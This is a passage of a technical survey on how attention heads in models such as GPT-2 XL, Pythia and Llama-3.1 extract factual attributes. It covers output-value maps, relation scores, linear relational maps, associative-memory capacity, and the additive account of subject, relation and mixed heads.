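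Elhelo and Geva ran this procedure on all 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, and GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of them. The share was 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers but 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. Early layers may use features that do not correspond to output tokens, in which case a table of tokens would not show what their heads do.

Some of the patterns look useful for recalling facts. For example, head 3 in layer 15 of Pythia 6.9B links historical names to years, such as "Roosevelt" to 1943 and 1941, and "Napoleon" to 1800. Elhelo and Geva examined 107 heads with a pattern and found that 38% had a semantic one. The rest had patterns that have little to do with facts, such as those involving capital letters or completing words.

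Five graduate students checked the descriptions for a random sample of 272 heads. In 80% of cases, GPT-4o was right about whether a head had a pattern, and 87% of its errors were patterns that the students could not see. Correcting the 62% for both kinds of error gives about 47%, so people can find a clear pattern in roughly half of the heads without running the model.

### Scoring a head on a whole relation

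Elhelo and Geva call their method MAPS. Besides looking for a head's strongest mappings, it can start from a chosen relation and measure how well each head implements it. Let D_R be a list of token pairs for relation R, such as (Bulgaria, Sofia) and (Chile, Santiago) for countries and capitals. The relation score is

φ_R(M) = (number of pairs (s, t) in D_R with t in the top k of row s) / |D_R|

If a head has the right capital among its top k entries for half of the countries, it scores 50%. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. To find heads that suppress an answer, they apply the same score to −M.

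They tested 20 relations, two of them for translation. The rest were factual, linguistic (adjective to comparative) or algorithmic (word to first letter). The six models were GPT-2 XL, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. For most relations they set k to 10, but to 25 for the Llama models, whose vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens has more ways of writing the same word. They kept only pairs in which both words are single tokens, so the lists are short. GPT-2's lists have 43 pairs for countries and capitals and 40 for products and companies.

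In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads passed the threshold for at least one relation, including 60 for country to capital. The best head for that relation had the right capital in its top ten for 98% of countries. Elhelo and Geva repeated the test with random matrices that matched the mean and spread of the real ones in each layer. Five of the random matrices passed in GPT-2 XL, and none did in the other models.

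This rules out the idea that similar embeddings alone produce the scores, but a head could still pass the threshold by promoting capitals in general. With k = 10 and 43 countries, a head that wrote the same ten capitals for every country would score 10/43, or 23%, and pass. The best head in GPT-2 XL scores 98%, so it must distinguish between countries, but a head that scores 20% need not. The problem is greater in Llama-3.1, where k = 25 and there are 45 countries. There a fixed list could score up to 56%, which is more than the 49% scored by the best head in Llama-3.1 8B. A real fixed list would probably score lower, since spelling variants of the same capital would take up some of the 25 places. Still, the threshold alone cannot separate heads that distinguish between countries from heads that promote capitals in general, and the count of 60 may include both.

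### From embeddings to the vectors that heads really read

A head that extracts an attribute reads the enriched subject representation, not the subject's embedding. To see how much this matters, Elhelo and Geva compared the relation scores with what the heads wrote when the model ran. They used short prompts such as "This is a document about England", took each head's output at the position of "England", and projected it to the vocabulary. They then recalculated the relation score with these projections in place of the rows of M, and measured the correlation between the two scores across all heads. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still recommends projecting a head's output to the vocabulary to find out what the head adds to the residual stream.

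They did this twice. In the version without context, the head could attend only to the subject token itself. This is the more relevant version for factual recall, because a head that attends fully to the subject writes the same vector there as it would at the final position. The vector it reads has still passed through all the earlier layers. With context, the head attended to the prompt as usual. These are the results for factual relations in Llama-3.1 8B:

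| Relation | Highest relation score of any head | Correlation without context | Correlation with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Country to language | 0.31 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Object to category (tiger, animal) | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Product to company (Xbox, Microsoft) | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Work to location (chef, kitchen) | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

The table of weights is thus a good guide to which heads promote capitals but a poor one for companies. Elhelo and Geva note that some of the low correlations are for relations that no head implements well, as the highest relation scores show. If nearly all heads score close to zero, small accidental differences will weaken the correlation. In GPT-2 XL, where the best head for product to company scores 0.65, the correlation for that relation is 0.96. So the method can handle such facts, but in Llama-3.1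 8B the weights of single heads reveal little about them. The prompt "Beats Music is owned by" involves much the same kind of fact.

A high correlation here means that the same heads score well on both measures, but a head could score 0.4 from its weights and 0.4 from its outputs while promoting the right capital for a different set of countries in each. Elhelo and Geva also found that removing the highest-scoring heads usually makes the model's answers for that relation worse, which is better evidence that the model uses the heads with high scores.

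The scores depend only on W_OV, so they describe what a head would write if it attended to the subject. Head 11 in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, which copies names, has a relation score of 0.88. Its outputs scored only 0.23 on "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 0.92 on a prompt that gave two examples of copying a name. Elhelo and Geva attribute such changes to how much the head attends to the name.

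Analyzing the weights alone also treats every direction in the residual stream as equally likely to occur. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) tries to correct for this when comparing heads. It measures the overlap between the subspaces that their OV circuits read from and write to, and uses data to weight the comparison.

The table also works poorly for names that span several tokens. GPT-2's tokenizer splits the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", so the table has a row for each fragment but none for Mennea. Earlier layers gather the whole name at the position of "nea" before the head reads it, and the embedding of "nea" alone is a poor substitute for the resulting vector. Geva and colleagues' test accepted a match from any fragment, which helps with "iPod Classic" but not with a name whose fragments mean nothing on their own.

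Elhelo and Geva checked whether relation scores from single-token words still predict what heads do with longer names. They collected multi-token subjects for 11 relations and repeated the correlation experiment in GPT-2 XL and the two Pythia models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was higher than the single-token correlation or within 0.05 of it. For country to capital in GPT-2 XL without context, the correlation was 0.97, compared with 0.98 for single tokens.

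A head that links short country names to their capitals therefore tends to do the same for long ones, even though its table has no row for them. A missing entry is thus weak evidence that a head doesn't extract an attribute. A head may still have turned the enriched subject representation into the attribute in the 70% of GPT-2 XL's extraction events for which Geva and colleagues found no match.

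## Applying a head's output-value map to the subject's representation

To apply a head's map to a name that has no row in the token table, researchers can run the model up to that head's layer, take the vector x at the last subject token, and calculate

x W_OV U

This method uses the table's formula but replaces the token's embedding with the enriched subject representation. It gives the scores the head would write if it attended only to the subject. A lower attention weight would shrink these scores without changing their order, so they are a fair guide to which attributes the head extracts. In one study of Pythia-2.8B, a single head's map was enough to pick the right sport out of three for 98% of the athletes tested.

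### A classifier taken from the weights

Suppose only three answers matter: "baseball", "basketball" and "football". If we keep only those three columns of U, W_OV U also has three columns, and the highest of the three scores gives the sport. The head then works as a linear probe, which is a linear classifier applied to a model's internal vectors. Researchers usually train probes on labelled examples, but this one comes directly from the model's weights.

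Google DeepMind's interpretability team built this probe in December 2023, while studying how Pythia-2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. Each prompt gave an example about Tiger Woods and golf before naming the athlete. The team used path patching to find the important heads. They took a component's output from a prompt about an athlete in another sport and inserted it only on the direct path to the final scores. Few components had much effect. The six most important heads mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name, and head 20 of layer 16 (L16H20) mattered most.

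The team then dropped everything the model does from layer 16 on and scored each sport t with L16H20 alone:

score of t = (x − x̄) W_OV u_t

Here x̄ is the average of the vectors x, and subtracting it serves as a classifier's bias term. Accuracy fell from 100% to 98%. The model starts at 100% because the team kept only athletes whose sport it predicted with a probability above 50%. Part of the loss occurs because L16H20 attends to an earlier token of some athletes' names, while the probe always uses the last one. The model may have already identified the person by that earlier token.

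The 98% refers to a choice among three words, not to L16H20's share of the score for "basketball". The team expected later heads to strengthen the signal without changing which sport ranks first.

Those later heads also depend on L16H20. At the last token of the name, L16H20 typically attends to that same token and adds its output there, where heads in later layers can read it. Much of the effect of the second to sixth most important heads came from this output, so the six heads that favour "basketball" are not separate sources of evidence. This complicates the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues, which treats the heads' contributions as independent. L16H20 and the second most important head, L21H9, are among the subject heads their paper lists for sports.

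For much of the project, the Google DeepMind team had used a trained probe, which was quicker to set up but prone to overfitting. The residual stream of Pythia-2.8B has 2,560 dimensions, more than the number of athletes, so a linear classifier can almost always sort the 1,500 athletes' vectors into any three groups, even random ones. A trained probe therefore counts as evidence only if it also classifies athletes outside its training set correctly. L16H20's output-value map was not fitted to the labels. The team did use the athletes to choose the head, but that leaves far less room for overfitting than fitting thousands of weights. They warn that the risk grows if researchers try every head and keep the best.

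A trained probe shows that the sport is present in the vector, whether or not the model uses it, whereas the head's own map, used as a probe, is a calculation that the model performs whenever L16H20 attends to the name.

### What other heads write for the same subjects

Chughtai and colleagues applied the same formula to several heads in Pythia-2.8B, but looked at the whole vocabulary. They listed only tokens to which a head's scores gave a probability above 1%:

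| Head | Michael Jordan | Roger Federer | Stephen Hawking | The Colosseum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L16H20 | basketball, NBA | singles, ATP, tennis | none | none |
| L21H9 | basketball, shooting | tennis | none | fight |
| L22H17 | basketball, NBA | court, final, serve | none | none |
| L17H2 | USA, America, Chicago | Switzerland, Swiss | England, Britain, London | Italy, Rome |

Besides separating the three sports, L16H20 ranks sporting words above the rest of the vocabulary for athletes and promotes nothing strongly for a physicist. Basketball is the only sport L22H17 extracts, and Google DeepMind likewise found this head consistently important only for basketball players. L21H9 covers slightly more than sport, since it promotes "fight" and, less strongly, "boxing" for the Colosseum.

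Some of the readouts are wrong. Head L16H12 ranks "Swedish" above "Danish" for Niels Bohr. L17H17, which extracts countries, gives "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, presumably because the vector still carries the country's name along with the player's. These are selected examples, so they show what kinds of attributes a head extracts but not how often it gets them right.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a variation that uses a single direction instead of an athlete's full vector. It applies a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break internal vectors into many simpler directions called features, to layer 9 of an 18-layer model. For "Michael Jordan", it identifies the feature at "Jordan" that most raises "basketball" over "golf". This feature also responds to texts with words such as "layup" and "point guard". The analysis then passes the feature's direction through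 each head's W_OV and the unembedding.

Many heads turned the basketball feature into basketball words, and the top five were in layers 11, 13 and 14. The same heads produced baseball words from a baseball feature and tennis words from a tennis feature. The note is informal, and each feature comes from a single athlete. Still, its results show that such a head needs only a link from a general basketball direction to the word "basketball", and no information about Michael Jordan.

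### Linear maps for whole relations

A head's map is linear, but the rest of the model is not, so it is surprising how well a single linear map can sometimes replace the whole path from subject to answer. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated the model's final vector for a relation r as

F(s) ≈ β s W_r + b_r

where s is the subject's vector at a middle layer. They didn't train W_r in the usual way. They took the model's Jacobian, which records how the final vector changes with each small change in s, and averaged it over eight examples of the relation. The constant b_r is the part of the output that doesn't vary with the subject, and β corrects for the Jacobian's tendency to underestimate the size of the changes.

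"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, and called a linear map faithful when its top token matched the model's own prediction. For almost half of the relations, the two matched more than 60% of the time. The inverse of the map could also be used to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model answered "guitar" instead of "trumpet". Other relations, such as a company's CEO, had no good linear map even though the model answered them correctly.

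The fitted map W_r includes a weighted sum of the heads' own maps. If the attention weights stay fixed, a head at the final position that gives the subject a weight of α contributes α W_OV to the direct part of the Jacobian. W_r also includes the effects of changes in attention, routes through other positions and processing in later layers. A faithful W_r is therefore evidence that the whole calculation is nearly linear for one relation, but it doesn't identify the components that perform it. For sports, the OV map of L16H20 identifies one such component, which is why Chughtai and colleagues speak of finding linear maps "in the wild". The lack of a faithful W_r is weaker evidence, since heads may still extract a relation's attributes before nonlinear layers process them.

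Fitted maps are also less specific than their names suggest. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract broad properties. For example, the maps for the country of a capital city and the country of a food both give the country of whatever they receive. L17H2 similarly gives countries for footballers, physicists and buildings.

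Whether a linear map works seems to depend largely on the subject's vector. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, tried to predict the faithfulness of 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B without using the relations. They computed Jacobians for the neutral prompt "X is known for", applied them to each subject, and checked how highly the result ranked the answer the model gives when asked about the relation. This rank predicted faithfulness with a correlation of 0.74. Faithfulness was 87.5% for capitals but only 7.5% for people's fathers.

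There were exceptions. Maps for a person's university were more faithful than predicted, but the model's first token was just "University" for 54 of 91 people, so the map had little to extract. Maps for company CEOs were less faithful than predicted. There are hundreds of possible names, so the right one can be hard for a linear map to pick out even when it is fairly prominent in the subject's vector.

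### Whether the head stores the fact

For athletes, the evidence strongly suggests that L16H20 reads the sport from the vector at the end of the name, such as the one at "Jordan" in "Michael Jordan", rather than storing the link between athlete and sport in its weights. When the Google DeepMind team applied the L16H20 probe to earlier layers, adjusting only the average x̄, it was about 90% accurate by layer 6 and had nearly levelled off by layer 8. After layer 1, the vector held the tokens of the name but represented the sport poorly. The head's weights are the same in each case, so the improvement must come from the vector. The probe also worked almost as well when the prompt was just the athlete's name, so the model computes the sport even when nothing in the prompt indicates that it will be needed.

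Other results also support this. L16H20's input comes mostly from MLP layers at the last token of the name. Hernandez and colleagues found that their maps were far less faithful when applied to the subject's raw embedding, and Geva and colleagues found that feeding early subject representations to later layers lowered the extraction rate.

The best evidence that the head itself stores the association is the token table, which matched 30% to 39% of extraction events even though its rows start from raw embeddings. But each entry e_s W_OV u_t is a product of three parts, and any of them can hold the association. The embedding of "iPod" may already contain information about Apple, which the head then translates into the word "Apple" as it would for any other company. The random matrices that Elhelo and Geva used as a control can't distinguish a stored fact from a general translation, because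 a random matrix would destroy both.

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* concludes that Qwen-based models store many of their facts in early attention layers, but its evidence has a similar problem. Blocking those layers removes many attributes from the subject's vector. This shows that the layers are necessary, which they could be without storing the facts, because early attention also has to combine the tokens of a name. Removing either of the first two attention layers in Pythia-2.8B also ruined its recall of sports, even though the MLPs do most of the lookup in that model.

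### Heads as associative memories

Could a head's weights store facts at all? They could, and in large numbers. The standard way to store pairs in a matrix is to add up one outer product for each pair:

W = Σ_s e_sᵀ u_f(s)ᵀ

where f(s) is the answer for subject s. (An outer product multiplies a column by a row to give a full matrix.) Multiplying by a subject's embedding gives

e_s W = Σ_s′ (e_s · e_s′) u_f(s′)ᵀ

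If all the vectors have length 1 and random directions, e_s · e_s is 1, while the dot products of e_s with other subjects' vectors are about 1/√d in size. The output is therefore the right answer's vector plus noise.

The noise limits how many pairs can be stored. Each stored pair adds about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d to a typical wrong answer's score, with a random sign, so N pairs add about √N/d. This stays well below the right answer's score of 1 as long as N is well below d². Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that the construction works up to this limit, apart from logarithmic factors. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives their condition as d² ≫ N (log N)⁴ and traces the construction to Teuvo Kohonen's 1972 work.

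The limited rank m of a head's W_OV lowers the capacity from about d² to about md. In GPT-2 XL, md is 64 × 1,600 = 102,400 for each head. This figure isn't an estimate of how many facts a head holds, because the theorem leaves out a constant and the logarithms are large.

The proof also assumes that every subject has a different answer, which is far from true for sports. If a third of the athletes play basketball, their noise terms point towards "basketball" and add up to about √(N/3d), so N has to stay near d instead of d². Nichani and colleagues note that the capacity can fall this low when subjects share answers. Storing athletes one by one would therefore be an inefficient use of a head, since reading a shared basketball direction takes only one pair.

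Nichani and colleagues then showed how heads could recall facts in a one-layer model. The model receives a subject token and a relation token among random noise tokens and has to output the answer. Each head attends only to the subjects and relations assigned to it. When it attends to a subject, it writes all of that subject's answers, and when it attends to a relation, it writes all the answers that relation can have. The correct answer is the only token in both groups.

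Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, gave a related construction in March 2026. One head attends to the relation and writes all attributes of that type. Another attends to the subject and writes the negative of every attribute that doesn't belong to it. For the capital of France, the idealised scores in the two constructions are:

| Token | Nichani: subject + relation | Vasudeva: subject + relation |
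|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Berlin | 0 + 1 = 1 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| French | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| German | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 + 0 = −1 |

Every total on the right is 1 lower than the corresponding total on the left, so both constructions favour "Paris" over the other attributes by the same margins. Whether a subject head promotes the right attributes or suppresses the wrong ones depends partly on the choice of zero point. In both constructions, neither head has to determine the answer alone, much as in the additive account of Chughtai and colleagues.

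The proofs make different assumptions. Nichani and colleagues use fixed random embeddings and require each relation to have a separate set of answers. The embedding dimension must exceed both the number of relations and the number of answers per relation, and the heads' total dimension must exceed S + R, again up to logarithmic factors. Vasudeva and colleagues give each token its own coordinate, so tokens don't interfere with one another and the question of capacity doesn't arise. Their model has one layer and no MLP, and its heads attend to exactly the right token.

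Both results show that suitable weights exist, but training might find others. Vasudeva and colleagues checked by training a small three-head model. One head's output closely matched that of the predicted relation head, and another's matched that of the predicted subject head, including its negative sign.

The theory is less decisive about whether large models store facts in their attention heads. Nichani and colleagues proved that a transformer can also store the facts in an MLP, with the heads only copying the subject and relation. Their small trained models reached nearly perfect accuracy with various mixtures of attention and MLP parameters.

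### Facts in the subject's vector

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (May 2026), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues constructed a model that stores facts in the subject embeddings instead of the attention and MLP weights. Each subject's embedding consists of R blocks, one for each relation, and each block holds a short code for the answer. The rest of the model only has to select the right block. They proved that an embedding of 6R log N + 1 numbers is enough for N subjects when a small MLP selects the block. A version without an MLP uses a slightly larger embedding and R heads, each with dimension 6 log N, the length of one block.

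Storing the facts still takes a similar total number of parameters, but most of them are now in the embeddings. The theorem assumes that each subject is a single token, that the embeddings can be learned, and that no two subjects have the same answer for the same relation. It allows different relations to share answers, which Nichani and colleagues do not.

The researchers trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With 16 relations, the models needed an embedding of at least 128 dimensions if it was learned and at least 512 if it stayed random. A linear map could recover each attribute from the learned embeddings almost perfectly.

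They then ran the kind of test that the token tables lack. They froze a trained model, invented new facts and rewrote the subjects' embeddings to encode them. The model answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly without further training, so its MLP had learned to select attributes in general, not just to return particular facts. However, these models spread their attention evenly over the prompt and used the MLP to select the attribute. Only the theorem supports the claim that heads can select attributes too.

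The two kinds of memory also differ in the errors they produce. When the embeddings were too small to hold everything, 78% to 84% of the models' wrong answers were true facts about the subject, but for the wrong relation. With fixed random embeddings, the share was 39% at similar accuracy.

Pretrained models have vectors of the kind this account requires, though mostly in later layers. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear maps from the subject's vector to the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. On Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the maps ranked the right token first in 53% to 55% of cases in two Llama models and Qwen3-14B, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. The maps worked best about three quarters of the way through each model. As the researchers acknowledge, this is correlational evidence from trained probes, so it doesn't show that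 any head uses these directions.

Rohweder and colleagues argue that lookup and geometric storage can both occur in the same model. Early and middle layers would look up facts and add them to the subject's vector, and later components would select from the result. L16H20 fits this description well. The heads that link countries to their capitals are harder to classify, because their tables work even on raw embeddings. A version of the swap test could help classify them. It would replace the part of the "France" embedding that predicts "Paris" with the part of the "Germany" embedding that predicts "Berlin", then check whether the head writes "Berlin".

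## What subject, relation and mixed heads write on a given prompt

A head's output-value map shows what the head would write if it attended only to the subject. On a real prompt, a head at the final position divides its attention between the subject, the relation and the rest of the text, so it writes a mixture. Chughtai and colleagues separated these mixtures by source token in Pythia-2.8B. Some heads supported the right answer almost entirely from the subject, others almost entirely from the relation, and many from both. The heads that read the relation mostly promoted answers of the right kind, such as sports or countries, without favouring the right one. On this evidence, the answer comes more from the sum of these contributions than from any single head that picks out the requested fact.

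### Splitting a head's contribution by source token

For a token t, with u_t as its column of U, a head's direct logit attribution is

DLA(t) = (1/σ) Σ_j α_j x_j W_OV u_t

where σ is the frozen divisor of the final normalisation. Grouping the terms by source position gives

DLA(t) = C_subject(t) + C_relation(t) + C_other(t)

In "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", C_subject is the sum of the terms for "Michael" and "Jordan", and C_relation is the sum of those for "plays the sport of". The parts add up only because they share one σ. Normalising each separately would rescale them by different amounts.

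C_relation measures what the head takes from the positions of the relation words. The vectors there may already contain information about the subject, because the relation words come after the subject and can attend to it. The relation words also include "of", which is at the final position.

Chughtai and colleagues applied this to 106 prompts covering 10 relations, such as a person's sport, a landmark's country and the main nutrient in a food. (The subjects they list for each relation add up to only 93.) For comparison, they also drew up two sets of attributes: S contains the subject's attributes under any relation, and R contains the relation's possible answers for any subject. For "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of", both sets include "basketball". S also includes "NBA", "Lakers" and "USA", and R also includes "tennis", "golf" and "football".

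Having both sets matters because circuit studies often measure only the difference in score between the right answer and one alternative of the same kind. A head that raises the scores of all sports equally doesn't change the difference between "basketball" and "tennis", so its effect wouldn't show up in this measure.

### The three types of head

For each head and each relation, Chughtai and colleagues averaged C_subject and C_relation for the right answer over all prompts with that relation. They call a head a subject head if its subject average is more than ten times its relation average, a relation head if the reverse is true, and a mixed head if it is important but falls in between. For sports, the ten heads with the largest contributions were two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads. For countries, they were four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads.

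Subject heads write attributes of the subject even when those attributes don't answer the prompt. On "Fact: Michael Jordan is from the country of", a subject head still significantly promotes "basketball", which Chughtai and colleagues call misfiring. Because the relation comes after the name, it can change only how much the head attends to the subject, and the subject heads they examined kept attending to it under many relations.

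The model's final ranking shows traces of this. For "Tom Brady plays the sport of", "football" comes first, "golf" third, "baseball" fourth and "quarterback" fifth. "Quarterback" describes Brady but is not a sport. For Stephen Hawking's university, "Cambridge" comes first, followed by "Edinburgh", "Manchester" and "Oxford", and "cosmology" ranks 47th out of about 50,000.

Other sports and universities rank so high because of the relation heads. On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the most important relation head promotes "games" most, then "roles", "role" and "genres". "Soccer" is sixth and "basketball" only 31st. The list also contains "ballet" and "violin", so the head seems to promote things people play, not just sports.

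Chughtai and colleagues tested whether these heads depend on the subject by replacing the outputs of the top five relation heads with their outputs from a prompt about a different subject. On sports prompts, average performance did not fall. On country prompts, the average log probability of the right answer did not fall either, but the gap in score between the two subjects' answers narrowed slightly. Relation heads in this model are therefore nearly, but perhaps not completely, independent of the subject.

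Mixed heads combine both kinds of contribution. Head 15 of layer 22 (L22H15) makes these contributions on "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of":

| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | about 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| sports | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

(The figure of 0.27 is what remains of the total for "games" after subtracting the relation's part. The totals also include small amounts from the "Fact:" prefix.)

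The relation contributes 0.056 more to "games" than to "basketball", but the subject contributes about 0.12 more to "basketball", so "basketball" has the highest total score. The subject supplies only 28% of this head's score for "basketball", but without it "games" would score higher.

### The additive account

Chughtai and colleagues say a model computes an answer additively when three conditions hold. First, several components must each raise the answer's score directly and independently. Second, the components must differ meaningfully in what they promote, so two copies of the same component that only make the model more confident don't count. Third, their contributions must reinforce one another on the right answer, even if some components would rank another token first on their own.

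Their illustration is a model that classifies numbers as divisible by 6 or not, although no part of it tests for divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "true" if the number is even, and another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The score for "false" is always 1.5. The model therefore outputs "true" for 12, which scores 2, and "false" for 8 and 9, which each score 1.

MLP layers at the final position make a fourth contribution to factual recall, alongside the three types of head. They too promote many answers of the right kind. When the prompt asks for the Eiffel Tower's country, their summed output most strongly promotes the tokens "Niger" and "Burk", the start of Burkina Faso, and does not favour France over other countries.

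The additive account differs from the selective extraction that Geva and colleagues proposed, in which the relation information at the final position acts as a query and the heads extract only the requested attribute. In the additive account, the heads extract other attributes as well, and the model predicts the right one because both the subject and the relation contribute to it. If the relation changes but the subject does not, selective extraction predicts that the heads will extract a different attribute, while the additive account predicts that they will extract mostly the same ones.

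The final scores of any transformer are sums of its components' outputs, normalisation aside, so additivity alone would not be much of a discovery. The more substantive claim is that the components differ in kind and work independently. Later sports heads depend on L16H20, which casts doubt on the claim of independence.

Chughtai and colleagues suggest that adding up several shallow circuits takes fewer consecutive steps than one precise lookup, though they don't claim to explain why a model would work this way. Small errors also have little effect after the softmax, since a slightly higher score for "quarterback" barely lowers the probability of "football" if "football" is far enough ahead.

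### How a layer can rank the answer first

The high extraction rates in GPT-2 XL look like evidence for selective extraction. The requested attribute is often the top token of a layer's output, which needs explaining if the heads bring over many attributes.

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, examined single heads in the same model without projecting their outputs to the vocabulary. They identified the information in a vector by finding the inputs that produce nearly the same vector. If those inputs all involve something Czech but otherwise differ, the vector holds little more than "Czech-related". A second model, based on GPT-2 Medium, generated candidate sentences, and GPT-2 XL then processed each one to check whether the head's output was close to the original.

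They studied the 25 heads in layers 24 to 47 that most often contribute strongly to what the final position receives. Six almost always carried information about the relation only, when they carried any. Head 24 of layer 24, for instance, produced nearly the same output for many sentences that shared only the words "developed by". Five other heads almost always carried information about the subject. The remaining 14 varied between inputs; head 19 of layer 35, for example, carried "Philippines-related" on one prompt and the relation "performs on" on another.

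The subject information usually did not depend on what the prompt asked. One head's output held "audio-related" although the prompt asked who owned the product. Another head's output held "soccer" when that was the right answer, but was nearly the same for a sentence about the language someone speaks. For the economist Joseph Schumpeter, one head carried his profession and another carried his nationality or language. The heads generally seemed to carry whatever was most prominent about the subject.

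Huang and colleagues point out that a sum of such heads can still favour the exact answer. For "LGA 775 is created by", heads that read the subject might promote "chip", "hardware" and "Intel", and heads that read the relation might promote "Apple", "Nintendo" and "Intel". Only "Intel" gets support from both, so it could be the top token of their summed output.

They offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it on extraction events. It works only if both kinds of contribution occur in the same layer. That is possible in at least two layers, because layer 29 contains a steady subject head (head 9) and a steady relation head (head 20), and layer 33 also contains one of each (heads 0 and 9). In other layers, the sum would need mixed heads or heads outside the 25. Some events have a simpler possible explanation. If the answer is the most prominent fact about the subject, a subject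 head may rank it first without using the relation, as L16H20 does with "basketball" for Michael Jordan in Pythia-2.8B.

The agreement between the two studies is valuable because their methods have different weaknesses. Direct logit attribution can mislead when a head writes information for a later component to use, because that information may not be visible in the vocabulary. *InversionView* avoids this problem, but it depends on a generator that may miss some relevant inputs and on a chosen threshold for "nearly the same". A loose threshold makes the information look more general than it is, but Huang and colleagues report that the requested attribute still did not stand out with a tighter one.

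One example suggests that the method detects information the model uses. On a prompt about York University, which is in Canada, one head's output contained Canada-related information. The output was similar for "U of York" but not for "University of York", which is in England. GPT-2 XL also mistakenly places "U of York" in Canada when it answers, and its most likely continuations of "U of York is located in" include "Toronto" and "Canada".

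With only 25 heads examined, other heads in GPT-2 XL may still select attributes by relation, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Subject information at the relation tokens

The two sources are less cleanly separated in the larger Pythia-6.9B, where Chughtai and colleagues found relation heads that promoted the right answer while attending only to the relation. The head L26H6 extracted "basketball" when the prompt was about Michael Jordan and "soccer" when it was about David Beckham, although it attended to the same words in both cases.

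The researchers suspected that earlier heads had already moved facts about the player to the relation tokens, so they blocked all attention from the relation tokens to the subject. With this attention blocked, L26H6 promoted a consistent set of sports regardless of the player, and it remained the most important relation head on many of the sports prompts.

The knockout confirms that L26H6 gets its information about the player through attention from the relation tokens to the subject, but it doesn't show which token L26H6 gets it from. That token might be "sport", or it might be "of", where earlier heads that attend to the subject write their results. If the block included "of", as its description suggests, it cut off the information at both tokens, so the knockout can't distinguish between them.

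A finer experiment on mixed heads in Pythia-2.8B blocked every relation token except the last from attending to the subject. Before the block, "basketball" ranked second on L22H15's relation side for Michael Jordan, "baseball" second for Mike Trout and "football" first for Tom Brady. The relation words are identical in the three prompts, so their vectors must have contained something about the subject. After the block, "football" fell to tenth and "baseball" to fourth, but "basketball" rose to first.

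Chughtai and colleagues report 18 such pairs of head and prompt. The right answer fell in rank in 11 of them, stayed in place in four and rose in three. The median fall was two places. The average was 167, but nearly all of that comes from one pair in which the answer started below 22,000th. So the earlier relation tokens hold some information about the subject in Pythia-2.8B, but the effect is uneven and mostly small, and "of" may supply much of the rest.

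This weakens the case for reading C_relation as "what the relation contributes". For L22H15, part of the 1.026 that "basketball" gets from the relation side may come indirectly from Michael Jordan. It also fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that newer models' answers often depend on information that leaves the subject's tokens early.

### How firm the types are

All three types also appear in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, at least for sports and countries. The boundaries between them are somewhat arbitrary, as Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge. L26H8 is classed as mixed, but for the Eiffel Tower it gives "France" 1.815 from the subject and only 0.086 from the relation, a ratio of 21 to 1. For the Colosseum and "Italy", the ratio is about 9 to 1. A stricter or looser threshold would change many heads' labels.

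A head's behavior can also change from one prompt to the next, which an average hides. L18H25, another mixed head, gives "basketball" 0.151 from the subject and 0.107 from the relation for Michael Jordan. For Tom Brady, it gives "football" 0.004 from the subject and 0.160 from the relation, which would make it a relation head if judged on that prompt alone. The 14 variable heads in *InversionView* suggest that such switching is common. "Subject", "relation" and "mixed" are probably best read as descriptions of a head's average behavior for one relation.

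The heads' specialities also don't correspond neatly to relations. Chughtai and colleagues collected the tokens that heads promoted most on 10,000 prompts from CounterFact. L21H9, one of the subject heads for sports, also promotes "beer", "coffee" and "gun". L22H15 promotes "television" and "payment" as well as "football". They think L18H25 contributes to sports prompts mainly because it covers transport, whose vocabulary includes "Golf" (a car as well as a sport) and "track".

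The data are a more serious limitation. Each relation has 6 to 15 subjects, and one of the subjects for "is a professor at the university of" is Charles Darwin, who never held a professorship. The researchers kept only facts that the model could state and whose answers can be identified by their first token, which mostly left categories such as sports, countries and cities. The answers in these categories are frequent words, which heads that cover several categories generally write more strongly than rare ones. Chughtai and colleagues say that the additive picture still holds for rarer answers but that single heads often show it less clearly. A question like who owns Beats Music has many more possible answers, and relation heads may narrow them down less.

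Removing any of the four kinds of contribution raised the average loss on every relation tested, but by very different amounts. The study does not establish that every prompt needs all four.

### Evidence from newer models

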